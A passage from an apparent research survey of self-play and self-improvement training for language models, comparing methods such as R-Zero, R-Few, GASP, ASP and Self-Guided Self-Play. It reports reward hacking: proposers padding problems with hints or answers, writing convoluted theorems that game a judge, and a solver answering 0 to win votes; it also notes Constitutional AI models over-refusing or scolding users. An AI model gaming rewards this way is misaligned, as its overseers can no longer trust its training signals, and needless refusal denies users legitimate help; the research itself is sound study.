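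*SPIRAL*, from 2025, extends self-play to board, card and negotiation games from TextArena, a collection of text-based games. It trains models through reinforcement learning over many turns of play. According to Liu and colleagues, SPIRAL shows that zero-sum games can teach reasoning that transfers to other tasks, but it depends on carefully designed games. SPAG's results suggest also comparing self-play with equally long training on ordinary examples, to separate the effect of the contest from that of extra practice. The need for people to design games may be easier to remove, because a model can write them, as in *GameSmith*.

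## How much human labelling is needed, and where does it help most?

R-Zero sets and marks its own problems, so it needs no human labels during training. *Guided Self-Evolving LLMs with Minimal Human Supervision* tests what a few labels would add. Its method, R-Few, adds anchor data to R-Zero's loop. This is a small pool of human-made questions and answers, meant to keep the generated ones close to what people want. The pool is a random 1% or 5% (about 2,300 or 11,600) of a collection of about 232,000 questions. Ma, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *General-Reasoner*, built that collection and trained models on all of it, so their results suggest what full labelling achieves.

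### Human examples in the prompt

Each time R-Few's proposer writes a question, its prompt includes zero to five randomly chosen examples from the pool. The proposer can imitate any examples it gets. Without them, it works as it does in R-Zero and can explore topics the pool doesn't cover. Base models tend to follow instructions less reliably in longer prompts, so a short round of supervised fine-tuning first teaches the proposer the required format.

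The team also describes rewarding each new question for its similarity to the human ones, measured with embeddings (lists of numbers that represent a text's meaning). But the printed reward formula contains only R-Zero's two parts, for difficulty and repetition, and the pseudocode omits the similarity term too. The experiments may not have used it, in which case only the examples in the prompt steered the proposer towards human questions.

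The solver trains on both kinds of question. It attempts each one eight times, and the method keeps those with a success rate between 30% and 70%. The reward for an answer is

reward = w·[matches the majority answer] + 2·w_h·[matches the human answer],

where each bracket is 1 if the statement is true and 0 otherwise, w and w_h are weights, and only questions from the pool can earn the second part.

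This extra weight probably has less effect than it seems to. If the majority answer matches the human one and both weights are 1, a right answer gets a reward of 3 instead of 1. But R-Few trains with GRPO, which divides by the standard deviation of the rewards and so cancels the difference.

The human answer matters when the majority is wrong. Suppose the right answer is 12, and the solver answers 12 three times and 15 five times. Training on the majority vote alone would push the model towards 15. With the human label, 12 earns 2 points and 15 earns 1, so training pushes the model towards 12. If the factor were 1 instead of 2, all eight answers would earn the same reward and the model would learn nothing from them.

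### What a few thousand labels gained

The table shows averages over five mathematics tests and four tests of general reasoning. SPICE relies on documents instead of labels.

| Training | Labelled questions | Qwen3-4B | Qwen3-8B |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 41.9 | 49.9 |
| Absolute Zero | 0 | 46.9 | 52.8 |
| R-Zero | 0 | 48.2 | 53.7 |
| SPICE | 0 | 51.4 | 55.4 |
| R-Few, 1% | about 2,300 | 49.9 | 55.1 |
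| R-Few, 5% | about 11,600 | 50.7 | 56.7 |
| General-Reasoner | about 232,000 | 54.3 | 56.0 |

On the smaller model, R-Zero achieved half of General-Reasoner's gain without any labels. The first 2,300 labels (the 1% pool) then added 1.7 points, or about 0.7 per thousand. The next 9,300 (the rest of the 5% pool) added 0.8 points, or less than 0.1 per thousand. General-Reasoner scored another 3.6 points higher with 220,000 more labels, but it is a different method without self-play, so its result is not exactly comparable. On the larger model, the first 2,300 labels added 1.4 points and the next 9,300 added another 1.6.

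On the larger model, which has eight billion weights, R-Few had a higher average score than General-Reasoner with a twentieth of the labels. That lead depends on one mathematics test, AMC, where R-Few scored 72.3 and General-Reasoner 64.8. On the other eight tests, R-Few averages 54.8 and General-Reasoner 54.9. Ma and colleagues, who introduced General-Reasoner, trained Qwen3 models with four and 14 billion weights but none with eight, so General-Reasoner's score at that size must come from a later run.

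The paper gives no error bars, and several of these differences are small enough to need them. On the smaller model, nearly two-thirds of the gain from enlarging the pool came from a single test, GPQA-Diamond. The comparison with SPICE is also rough, because the R-Few team copied SPICE's scores from the SPICE report. Taken at face value, those scores suggest that plain documents can help as much as several thousand labels.

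Removing parts of the method from the larger model gave these results:

| Version | Mathematics | General reasoning |
|---|---|---|
| R-Few, 5% | 71.0 | 38.9 |
| Without training the proposer | 68.0 | 37.4 |
| Without the proposer's format training | 69.1 | 37.9 |
| Without the filter for middling difficulty | 69.1 | 38.1 |

Even without a trained proposer, R-Few slightly outscored R-Zero, which averaged 67.6 and 36.3 with a trained one. Human examples seem to make up for much of what the proposer would otherwise have to learn. But the experiments don't show whether the labels matter in the proposer's prompt, in the solver's training, or both. Testing this would require one run with human items only in the prompt and another with them only in the training. Ordinary reinforcement learning on the 11,600 items alone would show how much self-play added.

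The questions from R-Few's proposer also stayed about as varied in wording and as long as they were at the start of training, while R-Zero's lost almost half their variety in the first 50 steps and later became very long.

When the team drew the pool of labelled examples from a single field, the model usually improved most in that field. Labels in mathematics helped across the widest range of fields, and labels in either business or economics also improved the model in the other. A developer can therefore use the field of a small pool to choose what the model gets better at.

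### How human are the labels?

R-Few used existing labels. Ma and colleagues began with about five million items from websites such as Stack Exchange and educational portals. They went back to the original pages and kept only questions with a human-written answer. They then used Google's Gemini 1.5 Pro to pick out about a million questions with short answers that a program or model could check. Another Gemini model labelled each question's subject and difficulty and tried to solve it eight times. The researchers removed questions that this model always or never got right, along with easier mathematics questions, which left about 230,000.

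People wrote the answers, but the pool includes only questions where at least one of Gemini's attempts agreed with the human answer. This filter removes many errors, but it also removes questions that are too hard for Gemini, including some with good human answers. The pool therefore depends on a strong model's judgement as well as on human labels.

The figure of 2,300 may not apply elsewhere, because the researchers could draw a clean sample from millions of pages that others had already collected and filtered. A hospital that wanted 2,300 good questions about its own procedures would have to write them, check them and probably throw many away.

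### Do the questions need answers?

People may not need to supply both the question and its answer. *SeRL* (Fang, Liu and colleagues, 2025) started with 500 competition problems from the MATH collection, without their answers. At every training step, the model writes new problems, using a few of these and some of its own recent ones as examples. A filter removes near-duplicates, problems that refer to pictures, and problems that are too long, short, easy or hard. The model's most common answer to each problem then serves as its label, as in R-Zero.

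The researchers also trained the same models on all 7,500 of the collection's training problems, once with the human answers and once with majority votes instead. These are averages over five mathematics tests:

| Training | Human problems | Human answers | Llama-3.2-3B | Qwen2.5-7B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 0 | 47.3 | 69.3 |
| Ordinary reinforcement learning | 7,500 | 7,500 | 53.8 | 69.6 |
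| Same problems, majority vote | 7,500 | 0 | 54.6 | 70.2 |
| SeRL, one round | 500 | 0 | 52.8 | 69.9 |
| SeRL, three rounds | 500 | 0 | 54.7 | 71.0 |

With the full set of problems, the human answers did not help either model. Using only 500 problems lowered the Llama model's score by about a point after one round, but two more rounds made up the loss. The fair comparison is after one round, because the models with human answers trained for only one.

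These results probably understate the value of answers. Most of the Llama model's gain came from TabMWP, a test of word problems with tables, where ordinary training raised its score from 46.4 to 69.9. As with OctoThinker-3B's jump on GSM8K, much of this gain may come from learning how to present an answer, which a model can also learn from a majority vote. Fang and colleagues also suspect that Qwen2.5 had already been trained extensively on MATH, in which case its earlier training included many of the missing labels.

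Voting is also useful only when the model is right fairly often. Without the difficulty filter, the Llama model learned to end every solution with the answer 0, which won every vote, and its score on one test fell from 52.6 to 11.6. Voting does not work for essays or proofs, because two good answers seldom match.

### Examples the model cannot solve

R-Few and SeRL choose their examples at random or evenly across difficulty levels. In *GASP*, Jana, Sancaktar and colleagues (2026) instead chose coding problems that their model couldn't solve. They trained several models on the real data and, from 601 contest problems, kept as "goalposts" the 146 that every version failed in 100 attempts.

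The proposer gets one goalpost at a time and first writes an easier problem on the same theme. The method keeps this problem if the solver succeeds on 30% to 70% of attempts. Without seeing the goalpost again, the proposer then writes a harder version, which the solver should solve on 10% to 50% of attempts. In one example, the goalpost is to find how far a man in iron armour can walk through a grid without being stopped by magnets. The easier problem is to find the largest connected open area in a maze, and the harder one allows diagonal moves. The solver trains on the two new problems but never on the goalpost.

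GASP builds on Absolute Zero and starts from the same Qwen2.5-Coder-7B model. The table shows the percentage of 216 newer contest problems solved in one attempt and within 20 attempts. The ranges are standard deviations over three runs.

| Training | Real problems | One attempt | 20 attempts |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 13.55 | 29.68 |
| Absolute Zero | 0 | 17.49 | 31.15 |
| GASP | 146, as guides only | 18.26 ± 0.68 | 33.69 ± 0.28 |
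| Ordinary reinforcement learning | 601 | 18.91 ± 1.40 | 33.10 ± 0.12 |
| GASP and ordinary reinforcement learning | 601 | 19.93 ± 0.88 | 34.46 ± 0.34 |

With one attempt, GASP's lead over Absolute Zero is about as large as the variation between runs. The lead is clearer with 20 attempts, although the Absolute Zero score comes from a single public model. GASP also solved 11 of the 146 goalposts at some point during its three runs, with up to 100 attempts each, but often failed on the same goalposts later. The public Absolute Zero model solved none.

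The guides matter more than the two-step design. When the proposer wrote only one hard problem per goalpost, the score with 20 attempts was 33.37, still well above Absolute Zero's.

Jana and colleagues picked the best version from each run by its score on the same 216 problems they used for their reported results, so the reported scores are somewhat too high. The solver trained on none of the real problems, but the researchers needed all 601, with their test cases, to find the 146 that the model couldn't solve.

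### When passing the tests is not enough

In *Anchored Self-Play for Code Repair* (Choi, Kaya and colleagues, 2026), human examples help even though a program can check every answer. In one role, the model puts a bug into a working program, and in the other it repairs the bug. Unit tests, small programs that check the code's behaviour, show whether the bug broke something and whether the repair worked, but not whether the bug resembles one that a programmer would make.

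The method, ASP, uses a set of reference bugs in two ways. It adds some of them to the repairer's training, and it gives the bug-writer a bonus for edits that resemble them:

reward = difficulty reward + 0.2·(similarity − recent average similarity).

The similarity term compares the edit's embedding with those of its five closest reference edits. Subtracting the recent average means that only bugs more realistic than usual earn a bonus. R-Few's text describes a similarity term of this kind, but its formula doesn't include one.

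The researchers used 900 reference bugs, but people didn't write all of them. A quarter came from annotators who introduced mistakes into correct programs. Another quarter were wrong programs by a language model that annotators then edited, and the other half were language models' own mistakes. This table gives the percentage of bugs from each source that Qwen2.5-Coder-7B repaired on 127 new tasks:

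| Training | Human bugs | Human-edited | Qwen's mistakes | gpt-oss's mistakes | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 58.3 | 30.8 | 7.1 | 7.0 | 25.8 |
| Supervised fine-tuning on correct repairs | 46.5 | 18.1 | 10.2 | 11.0 | 21.5 |
| Repairer only, with reference bugs | 58.3 | 30.7 | 10.2 | 12.6 | 27.9 |
| Self-play without references | 63.7 | 31.5 | 8.7 | 12.6 | 29.1 |
| ASP | 65.0 | 37.0 | 21.3 | 21.3 | 36.1 |

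In the table, self-play without references finished above the untrained model at repairing human bugs, and ASP scored a further 1.3 points higher, a gain of fewer than two of the 127 tasks. Choi and colleagues claim that self-play without references makes the model worse at these repairs and that ASP corrects this, but the decline they observed was from a peak earlier in training. With a second model, DeepSeek-Coder-6.7B, self-play did end slightly below the start, at 50.8 instead of 51.6, and ASP raised the score to 58.3. In another comparison, plain self-play with the first model scored only 31.7 on human bugs, half its score in the table, so the size of the effect is uncertain.

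The average score gives stronger evidence that the references help. Mixing them into the repairer's training raised plain self-play's score only from 29.1 to 29.5, and the similarity bonus alone raised it to 30.9, but using both raised it to 36.1. Supervised fine-tuning on bugs from the same sources made the model worse, so how much a label helps depends heavily on how training uses it.

The references also don't have to come from people. Averaged over the four sources, the scores are 34.5 with only model-made references and 32.0 with only human ones. The paper reports overall scores of 32.0 for model-made references and 34.4 for human ones, so the two totals appear to be swapped. Human references did slightly better on human bugs, 67.5 against 65.4. ASP began to help with as few as 50 references.

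### Principles in place of harm labels

People can also write down a rule once instead of applying it thousands of times. In *Constitutional AI*, Bai, Kadavath and colleagues (2022) replaced human labels for harmfulness with 16 written principles. Under one principle, the model should choose the answer that a "wise, ethical, polite and friendly person" would more likely give.

The method has two stages:

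1. A model answers a prompt designed to provoke harm, criticises its own answer according to a principle chosen at random, and rewrites it. A fresh model then learns from the rewritten answers by supervised fine-tuning.
2. That model writes two answers to each prompt, and another model picks the less harmful one according to a principle. These choices then train a reward model for ordinary reinforcement learning.

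The second stage used principles instead of human labels to produce 182,831 comparisons for harmfulness, but the loop still relied on people for every other type of label. The reward model also trained on 135,296 human comparisons for helpfulness, and the model that wrote the first answers and criticisms had already learned to be helpful from human feedback. People wrote 42,496 of the prompts meant to provoke harmful answers, and the researchers wrote worked examples of criticisms, rewrites and choices. Crowdworkers then made more than 18,000 comparisons to evaluate the results.

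In those evaluations, the crowdworkers found the resulting model less harmful than one trained on human labels for both qualities. Part of this advantage comes from a change in the crowdworkers' instructions. When people labelled the older data, they often rewarded evasive answers such as "I can't answer that". The new evaluators were told to prefer an answer that explained its objection, so they marked down a model trained to be evasive. Principles are attractive partly because the team could rewrite a few sentences when it changed its mind about what a good refusal looks like, whereas the old labels still reflected the old instructions.

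When Bai and colleagues trained a model too much on a set of principles, it scolded users or added stock phrases of comfort to almost every answer. Rewriting the principles to discourage these overreactions seemed to help, though they judged this only by reading samples.

### Where a label does the most good

The table lists the human input to six methods covered so far, excluding pretraining text.

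| Method | Demonstrations | Seeds | Judge | Example problems | Evaluation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SPIN | 50,000, mostly written by OpenAI models | Prompts from the same conversations | None; the demonstration always wins | None | Public benchmarks |
| Self-RedTeam | None new; most starting models had safety training | 26,000 requests labelled harmful or harmless | Classifier trained on labelled data | None | 14 benchmarks, many scored by classifiers |
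| GPT-Red | None new; starts from GPT-5.5 | OpenAI's stock of agent tasks | Programs and model judges | None reported | Held-out tasks and a human attack competition |
| Absolute Zero | None | One trivial program | Python | None; it uses its own earlier problems | Nine benchmarks |
| R-Zero | None | None | Majority vote | None | Public benchmarks |
| R-Few | Format training for the proposer | None | Majority vote, plus human answers for the pool | About 2,300 or 11,600 | Nine benchmarks |

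Zhao and colleagues describe Absolute Zero as using no human data, and it has the strongest claim to that description. Jana and colleagues say that it starts from 256 simple problems, which the model may have written from the first program. Even if people wrote those problems, the human contribution is tiny, because Python checks the model's work.

All six methods still need human work for evaluation. The mathematics and coding methods need little else, but both safety methods also need a judge trained to identify what people consider harmful or a program that detects successful attacks.

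Labels for the judge are therefore most valuable where nothing else can assess a response. A program or a vote can check a sum, and in SeRL's experiments human answers gave no improvement over the vote. But neither a program nor a vote can determine whether a reply to someone in distress was kind or dangerous. Developers can reuse judge labels, as Self-RedTeam did with WildGuard, but a judge needs a great many of them, and training magnifies its mistakes. Written principles reduce the number of labels needed if the model can apply them. Bai and colleagues tested models on 438 comparisons and found that larger ones were much better at this, and were approaching the performance of reward models trained on several hundred thousand human labels.

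Collecting example problems takes far fewer people. ASP improved with 50 references, GASP used 146 guides, and R-Few gained about 1.5 points from its first 2,300 questions. The examples mainly keep the proposer on relevant problems, which neither a vote nor a program can do. The best examples to collect are probably those the model fails on, in the field where it needs to improve. The evidence for this is limited because no study has compared random and hard examples in the same loop.

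The final test needs its own human labels, and enough of them to show whether the training labels improved the model. Suppose two models each get about half of a test right, and one is truly better by 1.5 points, roughly the gain from R-Few's first labels. If the models answered different questions, each would need about 8,500 questions for a difference of that size to be statistically significant at the usual 95% level. If they answered the same questions and disagreed on a fifth of them, about 3,400 would be enough. Both numbers are larger than R-Few's 1% pool.

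The test also has to stay out of training decisions, such as which version to keep. Choi and colleagues set aside 81 extra tasks for that choice, which took little extra work, while Jana and colleagues used their final test. In mathematics and coding, public benchmarks already supply most of the test labels, so the training labels look like most of the labelling work. A team that can collect a few thousand labels in a field without benchmarks should probably put most of them into the test and only a few hundred into examples. If neither a program nor a vote can judge the answers, the judge will need more labels than both the test and the examples.

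## Why do the gains level off?

R-Zero improved Qwen3-4B over its first three rounds, but its developers also found that longer training can reverse such gains. In *Questioning the Questions*, Li, Huang and colleagues (2026) ran R-Zero for ten rounds. The model's average score on seven mathematics tests rose from 46.2 to a peak of 49.1 in the third round, then fell to 34.6.

A loop can stall because the proposer repeats itself, because it learns to write problems that are hard but useless, or because practice has already brought out all of the model's latent ability, and each cause needs a different remedy.

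### When the proposer repeats itself

R-Zero already penalises repetition, but it detects only shared wording. Li and colleagues had OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol sort samples of 200 training questions by underlying task. The five most common tasks made up 17% of the sample in round one and 69% in round five. By then, R-Zero's measure was splitting the most common task into 22 groups. A question's penalty is its group's share of the batch, so splitting a task into many groups nearly removes the penalty. If one task fills 30% of a batch, each question on that task should lose 0.3 points, but with 22 equal groups it would lose only about 0.014.

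*R-Diverse* (Li, He and colleagues, 2026) calls this a "Diversity Illusion". It adds that R-Zero compares questions only within a batch, so the proposer can return to the same few patterns in every round.

*OCNR* (Lee, Nam and colleagues, 2026), presented at ICML, addresses repetition across rounds with a one-class novelty reward. A detector learns to recognise a single class, the problems that the solver has already trained on. It compares problems by the solver's internal representations, so two questions with different wording can still count as close. The proposer gets a lower reward for a new problem that is close to the old ones, which pushes it towards unfamiliar problems that the solver can still learn from.

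*OCNR* reports that its method gives consistent improvements and lets models keep improving for many more rounds. Li and colleagues rebuilt the method from the published description and found little effect. In the best of five rounds, it averaged 49.6 on Qwen3-4B, compared with 49.1 for R-Zero, and 28.1 on OctoThinker-3B, compared with 28.3 for R-Zero. But they were testing a rival method, and comparing each method's best round does little to test OCNR's main claim, that it prevents the later decline.

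The rival method, R-Quest, checks questions for repetition and validity. A frozen copy of the base model compares each question with eight others from the same batch, and the proposer gets no reward if any of them match. If one kind of task makes up a share p of the batch, a question of that kind passes with probability of about (1 − p)^8, which is 43% when p is 0.1 and 6% when p is 0.3. The solver learns to reject questions that have no proper answer.

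R-Quest was still improving in its tenth round, when it reached 51.9. Removing its repetition check made scores decline mildly, though they stayed above the base model's, while removing its validity check made them collapse in the later rounds. So repetition doesn't seem to be the main reason for R-Zero's fall. Comparing each question with 16 others reduced repetition further but lowered scores, perhaps because it also suppressed harder versions of familiar tasks. Another way to keep questions varied is to put human examples in the proposer's prompt, as R-Few does.

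### New questions for old answers

A fixed set of human problems can go stale too, because a model can keep earning the reward by repeating solutions it has memorised. Liang, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Pass@1*, refresh such a set with a method they call variational problem synthesis:

1. The model attempts problems with known answers, and the method picks out those it seldom gets right.
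2. From one of its correct solutions, the model writes new problems that should have the same answer.
3. The model solves the new problems, and the original answer serves as the label.

For example, a solution that multiplies 3 by 4 to find a rectangle's area could become a question about how many square tiles cover a floor. The answer is still 12, so nobody has to label the new question.

At first, the model earned a reward for writing any new problem that it could solve at least once. It learned to fill the problems with hints or include the answer. Liang and colleagues then rewarded only problems that the model solved some of the time, so problems that gave away the answer no longer earned a reward.

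The experiments used Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct, trained on about 17,000 problems and tested on six sets of hard competition questions. Ordinary reinforcement learning averaged 22.5% and the new method 27.9%. When ordinary training used as many problems and solutions as the new method, it averaged 24.6%, so the extra training explains less than half of the gain.

The method also magnified a bias in its source collection, where every answer is a whole number. New wording can get more training out of a set of labels, but it can't correct a bias in them. The model scored 75.6% on MATH-500, which also has other kinds of answers, compared with 87.0% after ordinary training. Adding 8,000 problems with more varied answers raised the score to 88.6%.

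### Hard problems that teach nothing

A proposer can also write problems that are new but useless. Li and colleagues found that 76.5% of R-Zero's questions were valid in round one and 39.5% in round five. The rest had contradictions, missing information or other faults. R-Zero keeps questions to which the solver gives differing answers, and this filter lowered the valid share further, to 27.6% in round five.

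To measure the harm, Li and colleagues took 1,273 of these questions and had GPT-5.6 Sol repair the 507 that were invalid. Training on the repaired set gave an average of 49.9, while training on the original set gave 46.5, barely above the untrained model. This is good evidence that invalid questions waste training. It is less clear how much R-Quest's validity check contributes by itself, because R-Quest also keeps training on a small set of questions that GPT-5.6 Sol labelled, with checked answers for the valid ones, and the version that collapsed apparently had no such set.

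Valid problems with reliable verdicts can also be useless. Bailey, Wen and colleagues (2026) studied this in *Scaling Self-Play with Self-Guidance*, using Lean, a language in which a computer can check every step of a mathematical proof. The aim was to prove as many theorems as possible from a fixed set of 3,323, which software had translated into Lean from ordinary problems and which remained after the researchers filtered out easy and apparently false ones.

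Their method, Self-Guided Self-Play (SGS), adds a third role called the guide. All three roles start from the same model, DeepSeek-Prover-V2-7B, but have separate weights. Each round goes as follows:

1. For each unsolved target, the proposer writes a simpler theorem that should help to prove it.
2. The solver makes eight attempts at every target and every new theorem, and Lean checks the proofs.
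3. The guide scores each new theorem for its relevance to the target and for how cleanly it is stated.
4. The solver trains on its correct proofs of theorems that it proves no more than half the time.
5. The proposer trains on the reward (1 − s) × guide score, where s is the solver's success rate on its theorem.

The proposer earns nothing if the solver never succeeds, or if the theorem is among the easiest 30% of the batch. The guide score is

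relevance + (2 − complexity) + (1 − redundancy).

Relevance runs from 0 to 5 and complexity from 0 to 4, while redundancy is 1 if the theorem has assumptions it doesn't need and 0 otherwise. If complexity is 3 or 4, the whole score is 0. If the solver proves a theorem in two of eight attempts, and the guide gives it a relevance of 4, a complexity of 1 and no redundancy, the proposer earns 0.75 × 6 = 4.5 before the method rescales rewards across the batch. If the theorem instead ended in a long string of unrelated alternatives, the proposer would earn nothing.

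Without the guide, the proposer learned to write that kind of theorem. After about four million attempts by the solver, the proposer's theorems had become long and convoluted. More than 80% ended in a list of alternatives joined by "or", compared with fewer than 10% of the targets, and their conclusions grew to nearly ten times the usual length. The solver could prove many of them, so it had more material to train on than with the guide, but it solved fewer targets. GPT-Red's early attackers similarly settled on one kind of attack when it kept earning reward.

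### How far did the guide move the limit?

Bailey and colleagues compared SGS with the best of three versions of ordinary reinforcement learning on the targets alone. They fitted a curve to each run to estimate where it would level off:

R = R₀ + (A − R₀) / (1 + (C_mid / C)^B).

R is the share of targets that the model has proved at least once after C attempts, R₀ is that share at the start, and A is the ceiling it approaches. C_mid is the number of attempts at which the model has made half of its total gain, and B sets how steeply the curve rises.

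The fitted ceiling for SGS was 67.1%, which Bailey and colleagues describe as 7% higher than the baseline's. SGS passed the baseline's fitted ceiling in fewer than 80 rounds, so showing that it exceeds that ceiling doesn't require extrapolating the SGS curve. Removing the last 30% of the SGS data lowered the estimated SGS ceiling by 1.6%, and estimates from random halves of the data varied by 1.1%.

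The guide's contribution is less certain. Without it, the ceiling was 65.5%, which is 1.6 points lower. If each estimate is uncertain by about 1.1 points, the difference is uncertain by about 1.6 points. SGS stayed ahead of the version without the guide throughout training, so the guide probably helped, but showing the proposer the unsolved targets mattered more. When the proposer had neither the targets nor the guide, the method did no better than the baseline.

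Freezing the proposer prevented its collapse but caused a different plateau. The solver soon mastered the kinds of theorem the proposer could write, which left little useful practice. *SCOPE* (Kwan, Gema and colleagues, 2026) likewise reports that a frozen proposer stalled after the first round on open-ended tasks.

The solver can also deprive the proposer of reward. When the solver was trained with CISPO, a method related to GRPO, its output became almost the same on every attempt. Its success rate on each theorem then moved towards 0 or 1, where the proposer earns no reward, and SGS did no better than CISPO alone.

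The paper compares the small model with DeepSeek-Prover-V2-671B, which is almost 100 times larger. After 200 rounds, the small model had proved more of the targets than the large one proved with four attempts at each. But the small model's total counts every theorem it proved at any point, and it made eight attempts a round, or 1,600 in all, at each theorem that stayed unsolved. It also trained on its successes. The comparison shows that long practice on a fixed set of theorems can make up for a large difference in size, but not that the small model would beat the large one on new theorems.

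### What stops the guide from being exploited?

The design doesn't guarantee that the guide will stay reliable. The guide is a language model, so the proposer can earn reward by exploiting its mistakes, as it could with any other learned judge.

Lean limits the damage because the proposer gets no reward for a high guide score alone. The solver must also find a valid proof, but not too easily. The targets also provide an outside check. If the proposer got high guide scores for useless theorems, progress on the targets should slow even while the proposer's reward stayed high. This would reveal the problem but not correct it.

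Bailey and colleagues also did some of the guide's work themselves before the main run. They read the proposer's theorems from a long trial run, looked for flaws and rewrote the guide's instructions to penalise them. The guide's scores stayed high throughout the main run, but they would also have stayed high if the proposer had learned to write flawed theorems that the guide failed to penalise. The theorems stayed about as short as the targets and seldom ended in alternatives, which is more reassuring. But the guide's instructions specifically penalised excess length and alternatives, and a longer run might produce a flaw that nobody had anticipated.

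It might be safer to use the guide to filter the solver's training data. In SGS, the guide only changes the proposer's reward, so the solver can still train on a theorem that the guide scores poorly. *Survive or Collapse* (2026) reports that a strict filter on the training data prevented collapse with every reward tested, and that none of those rewards prevented it without the filter. But those experiments used a different system, and a filter that relied on the same guide would still let through bad theorems that the guide fails to catch.

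The guide also never learns. Bailey and colleagues expect that harder targets will need a guide that learns, and suggest training it to favour theorems that soon lead to a proof of their target. Its judgements would then depend on results that Lean had checked, which would make a lasting exploit harder to find.

### New skill, or steadier use of old skill?

Even if the proposer writes perfect problems, the solver may limit the gains. Researchers disagree about whether this kind of training teaches a model new skills or only makes it use existing ones more reliably. One way to investigate is to compare success in one try with success in many. If a model solves a problem with probability p on each try, the chance that at least one of k tries succeeds, called pass@k, is 1 − (1 − p)^k.

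Consider a test with just two problems:

| | Problem A, one try | Problem B, one try | Average, one try | Average, at least one success in 100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 30% | 5% | 17.5% | 99.7% |
| After training | 90% | 0% | 45% | 50% |

Training has more than doubled the score that most benchmarks use, but the model can now solve only problem A. It solves A more reliably than before and has lost a skill it seldom used.

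*Self-Improvement in Language Models* (Huang, Block and colleagues, 2024) explains how a model can improve without learning anything new. A model that trains only on its own output, with no outside feedback, can't add to the information it has. But it may rate a good answer highly and still seldom produce it. Training can then "sharpen" the model, which means shifting its probabilities towards the answers it rates highest.

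In the simplest case, the rating is the logarithm of the probability that the base model gives to the whole answer. With the usual penalty for moving away from the base model, the best possible result of training is

p_new ∝ p_base · e^(log(p_base)/β) = p_base^(1 + 1/β).

Suppose the base model gives three answers with probabilities of 50%, 30% and 20%. With β = 0.5, training cubes these probabilities and rescales them to 78%, 17% and 5%. The model's accuracy rises from 50% to 78% if the first answer is right, but falls from 30% to 17% if the second is.

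Simple sharpening, in which the model samples many answers and trains on the one it rates best, also works only if the base model produces good answers often enough for some to appear in the sample. Huang and colleagues prove that reinforcement learning with deliberate exploration can avoid this requirement. But exploration only helps the model find answers it would rate highly, and if it rates a wrong answer highest, training will still push it toward that answer.

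### How much can a model's own checking add?

*Mind the Gap* (Song, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) measures how much a model could gain from checking its own work. The paper defines the generation–verification gap as the model's accuracy on the answers it approves minus its accuracy on all its answers. Suppose a model is right 40% of the time and approves 80% of its right answers and 40% of its wrong ones. Then 57% of the approved answers are right, so the gap is 17 points. If it approves right and wrong answers equally often, the gap is zero and the model learns nothing from filtering its answers.

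Song and colleagues measured this gap in base models from the Qwen, Llama and Yi families on two mathematics benchmarks. For small models such as Qwen-2 0.5B, nearly every method of checking gave no positive gap, even though the models got some answers right. With some methods, larger models could close a larger share of the distance to a perfect score, and that share grew steadily with the computing power used in pretraining.

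When the models trained repeatedly on answers they had approved, the gap fell to zero within a few rounds, and their answers became less varied. The gap closed about as quickly in larger models as in smaller ones. A larger model may therefore improve more before its gains level off, but not necessarily for more rounds.

A model that doesn't check its work has even less to gain. In *Demystifying Mixed Outcomes of Self-Training* (EACL 2026), Nakamura, Kiyomaru and colleagues had two OLMo-2 models write a billion tokens of text and continue their pretraining on it, for three rounds. Each text started from nothing, or from the first 3 or 64 tokens of a real document. The average score on six benchmarks never rose. After three rounds, it had fallen from 59.9 to between 58.4 and 59.0 for the 7-billion-weight model, and from 65.3 to between 63.1 and 63.6 for the 13-billion-weight model.

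The training set-up didn't cause the gains to level off. Training with the same settings on a billion tokens of curated real text raised the smaller model's score to 60.6 and left the larger one's at 65.3. Keeping only texts that the model predicted especially well, or especially badly, didn't produce a gain.

Nakamura and colleagues conclude that other studies of self-improvement probably succeed because people design pipelines that bring in intelligence from outside. Their experiment shows that more of a model's own writing isn't enough, but it doesn't directly test this explanation because it had no proposer, no solver and nothing to judge whether the text was correct.

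### Does checked training reach further?

The argument about information applies fully to R-Zero, whose labels come from the solver's own votes and so can also reinforce its errors. It doesn't apply in the same way when answers are checked by a program or against a human answer, because each check may provide information the model lacked. The evidence on how much this adds is mixed.

Liang and colleagues cite a 2025 study by Yue and colleagues as evidence for the sceptics. In that study, reinforcement learning with checked answers improved success only when the model had a few tries, and the base model did as well with tens or thousands. Liang and colleagues' own results are more favourable. The table shows the percentage of problems solved in one try and within 32 tries. The average covers all six competition tests.

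| Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct | AIME 2024 | AIME 2025 | OlymMATH, hard | Average of six |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before this training | 10.0 / 40.2 | 13.0 / 34.6 | 2.0 / 9.5 | 11.2 / 35.2 |
| Ordinary reinforcement learning | 28.8 / 52.5 | 30.0 / 42.4 | 4.8 / 18.3 | 22.5 / 44.6 |
| With variational problems | 39.3 / 70.8 | 40.5 / 65.2 | 2.7 / 16.7 | 27.9 / 53.1 |

Even ordinary training raised success within 32 tries, and the new problems raised it much further on the two AIME competitions but didn't help on the hardest test. Liang and colleagues used AIME scores to choose which version of each model to report, which probably inflates the results on those two competitions. But with a different training set, the new method beat ordinary training on all six tests at 32 tries.

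They also allowed up to 1,024 tries. On MATH-500, ordinary training eventually fell behind the starting model, as Yue and colleagues would predict, while the new method stayed ahead. On AIME, both kinds of training stayed ahead throughout, but results with so many tries are weaker evidence there because every answer is a whole number from 0 to 999. Random guessing would find the right answer about 64% of the time within 1,024 tries, compared with about 3% within 32.

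A model can't guess a Lean proof this way, so the SGS results are better evidence of new skill. Bailey and colleagues found that SGS proved more targets than repeated sampling from the original model, and almost 10% of the 1,346 targets that ordinary reinforcement learning never solved. However, SGS made about eight million attempts in total, while ordinary training made four million, or roughly 1,200 per theorem. A model that can prove a theorem once in 2,000 tries would fail in all 1,200 attempts more than half the time. Some of these successes may therefore come from skills the original model already had but seldom used.

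## What goes wrong when the model judges its own answers?

The proof checker Lean accepts or rejects proofs by the same rules throughout training. Most tasks have no such checker, and the easiest substitute is the model itself, since a model that can write answers can also grade them. But each update then changes how the model grades as well as how it answers.

Yuan, Pang and colleagues (2024), in *Self-Rewarding Language Models*, hoped to turn this into an advantage, because a model that gets better at following instructions might also get better at grading. They trained the 70-billion-weight Llama 2 on 3,200 requests with good human answers and 1,630 examples of grading an answer out of 5. An early version of the model wrote the comments and scores in the grading examples, and the researchers kept the ones that ranked answers as people had.

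Each round of self-training then had four steps:

1. A fixed model, Llama 2-Chat, writes new requests.
2. The current model writes four answers to each request.
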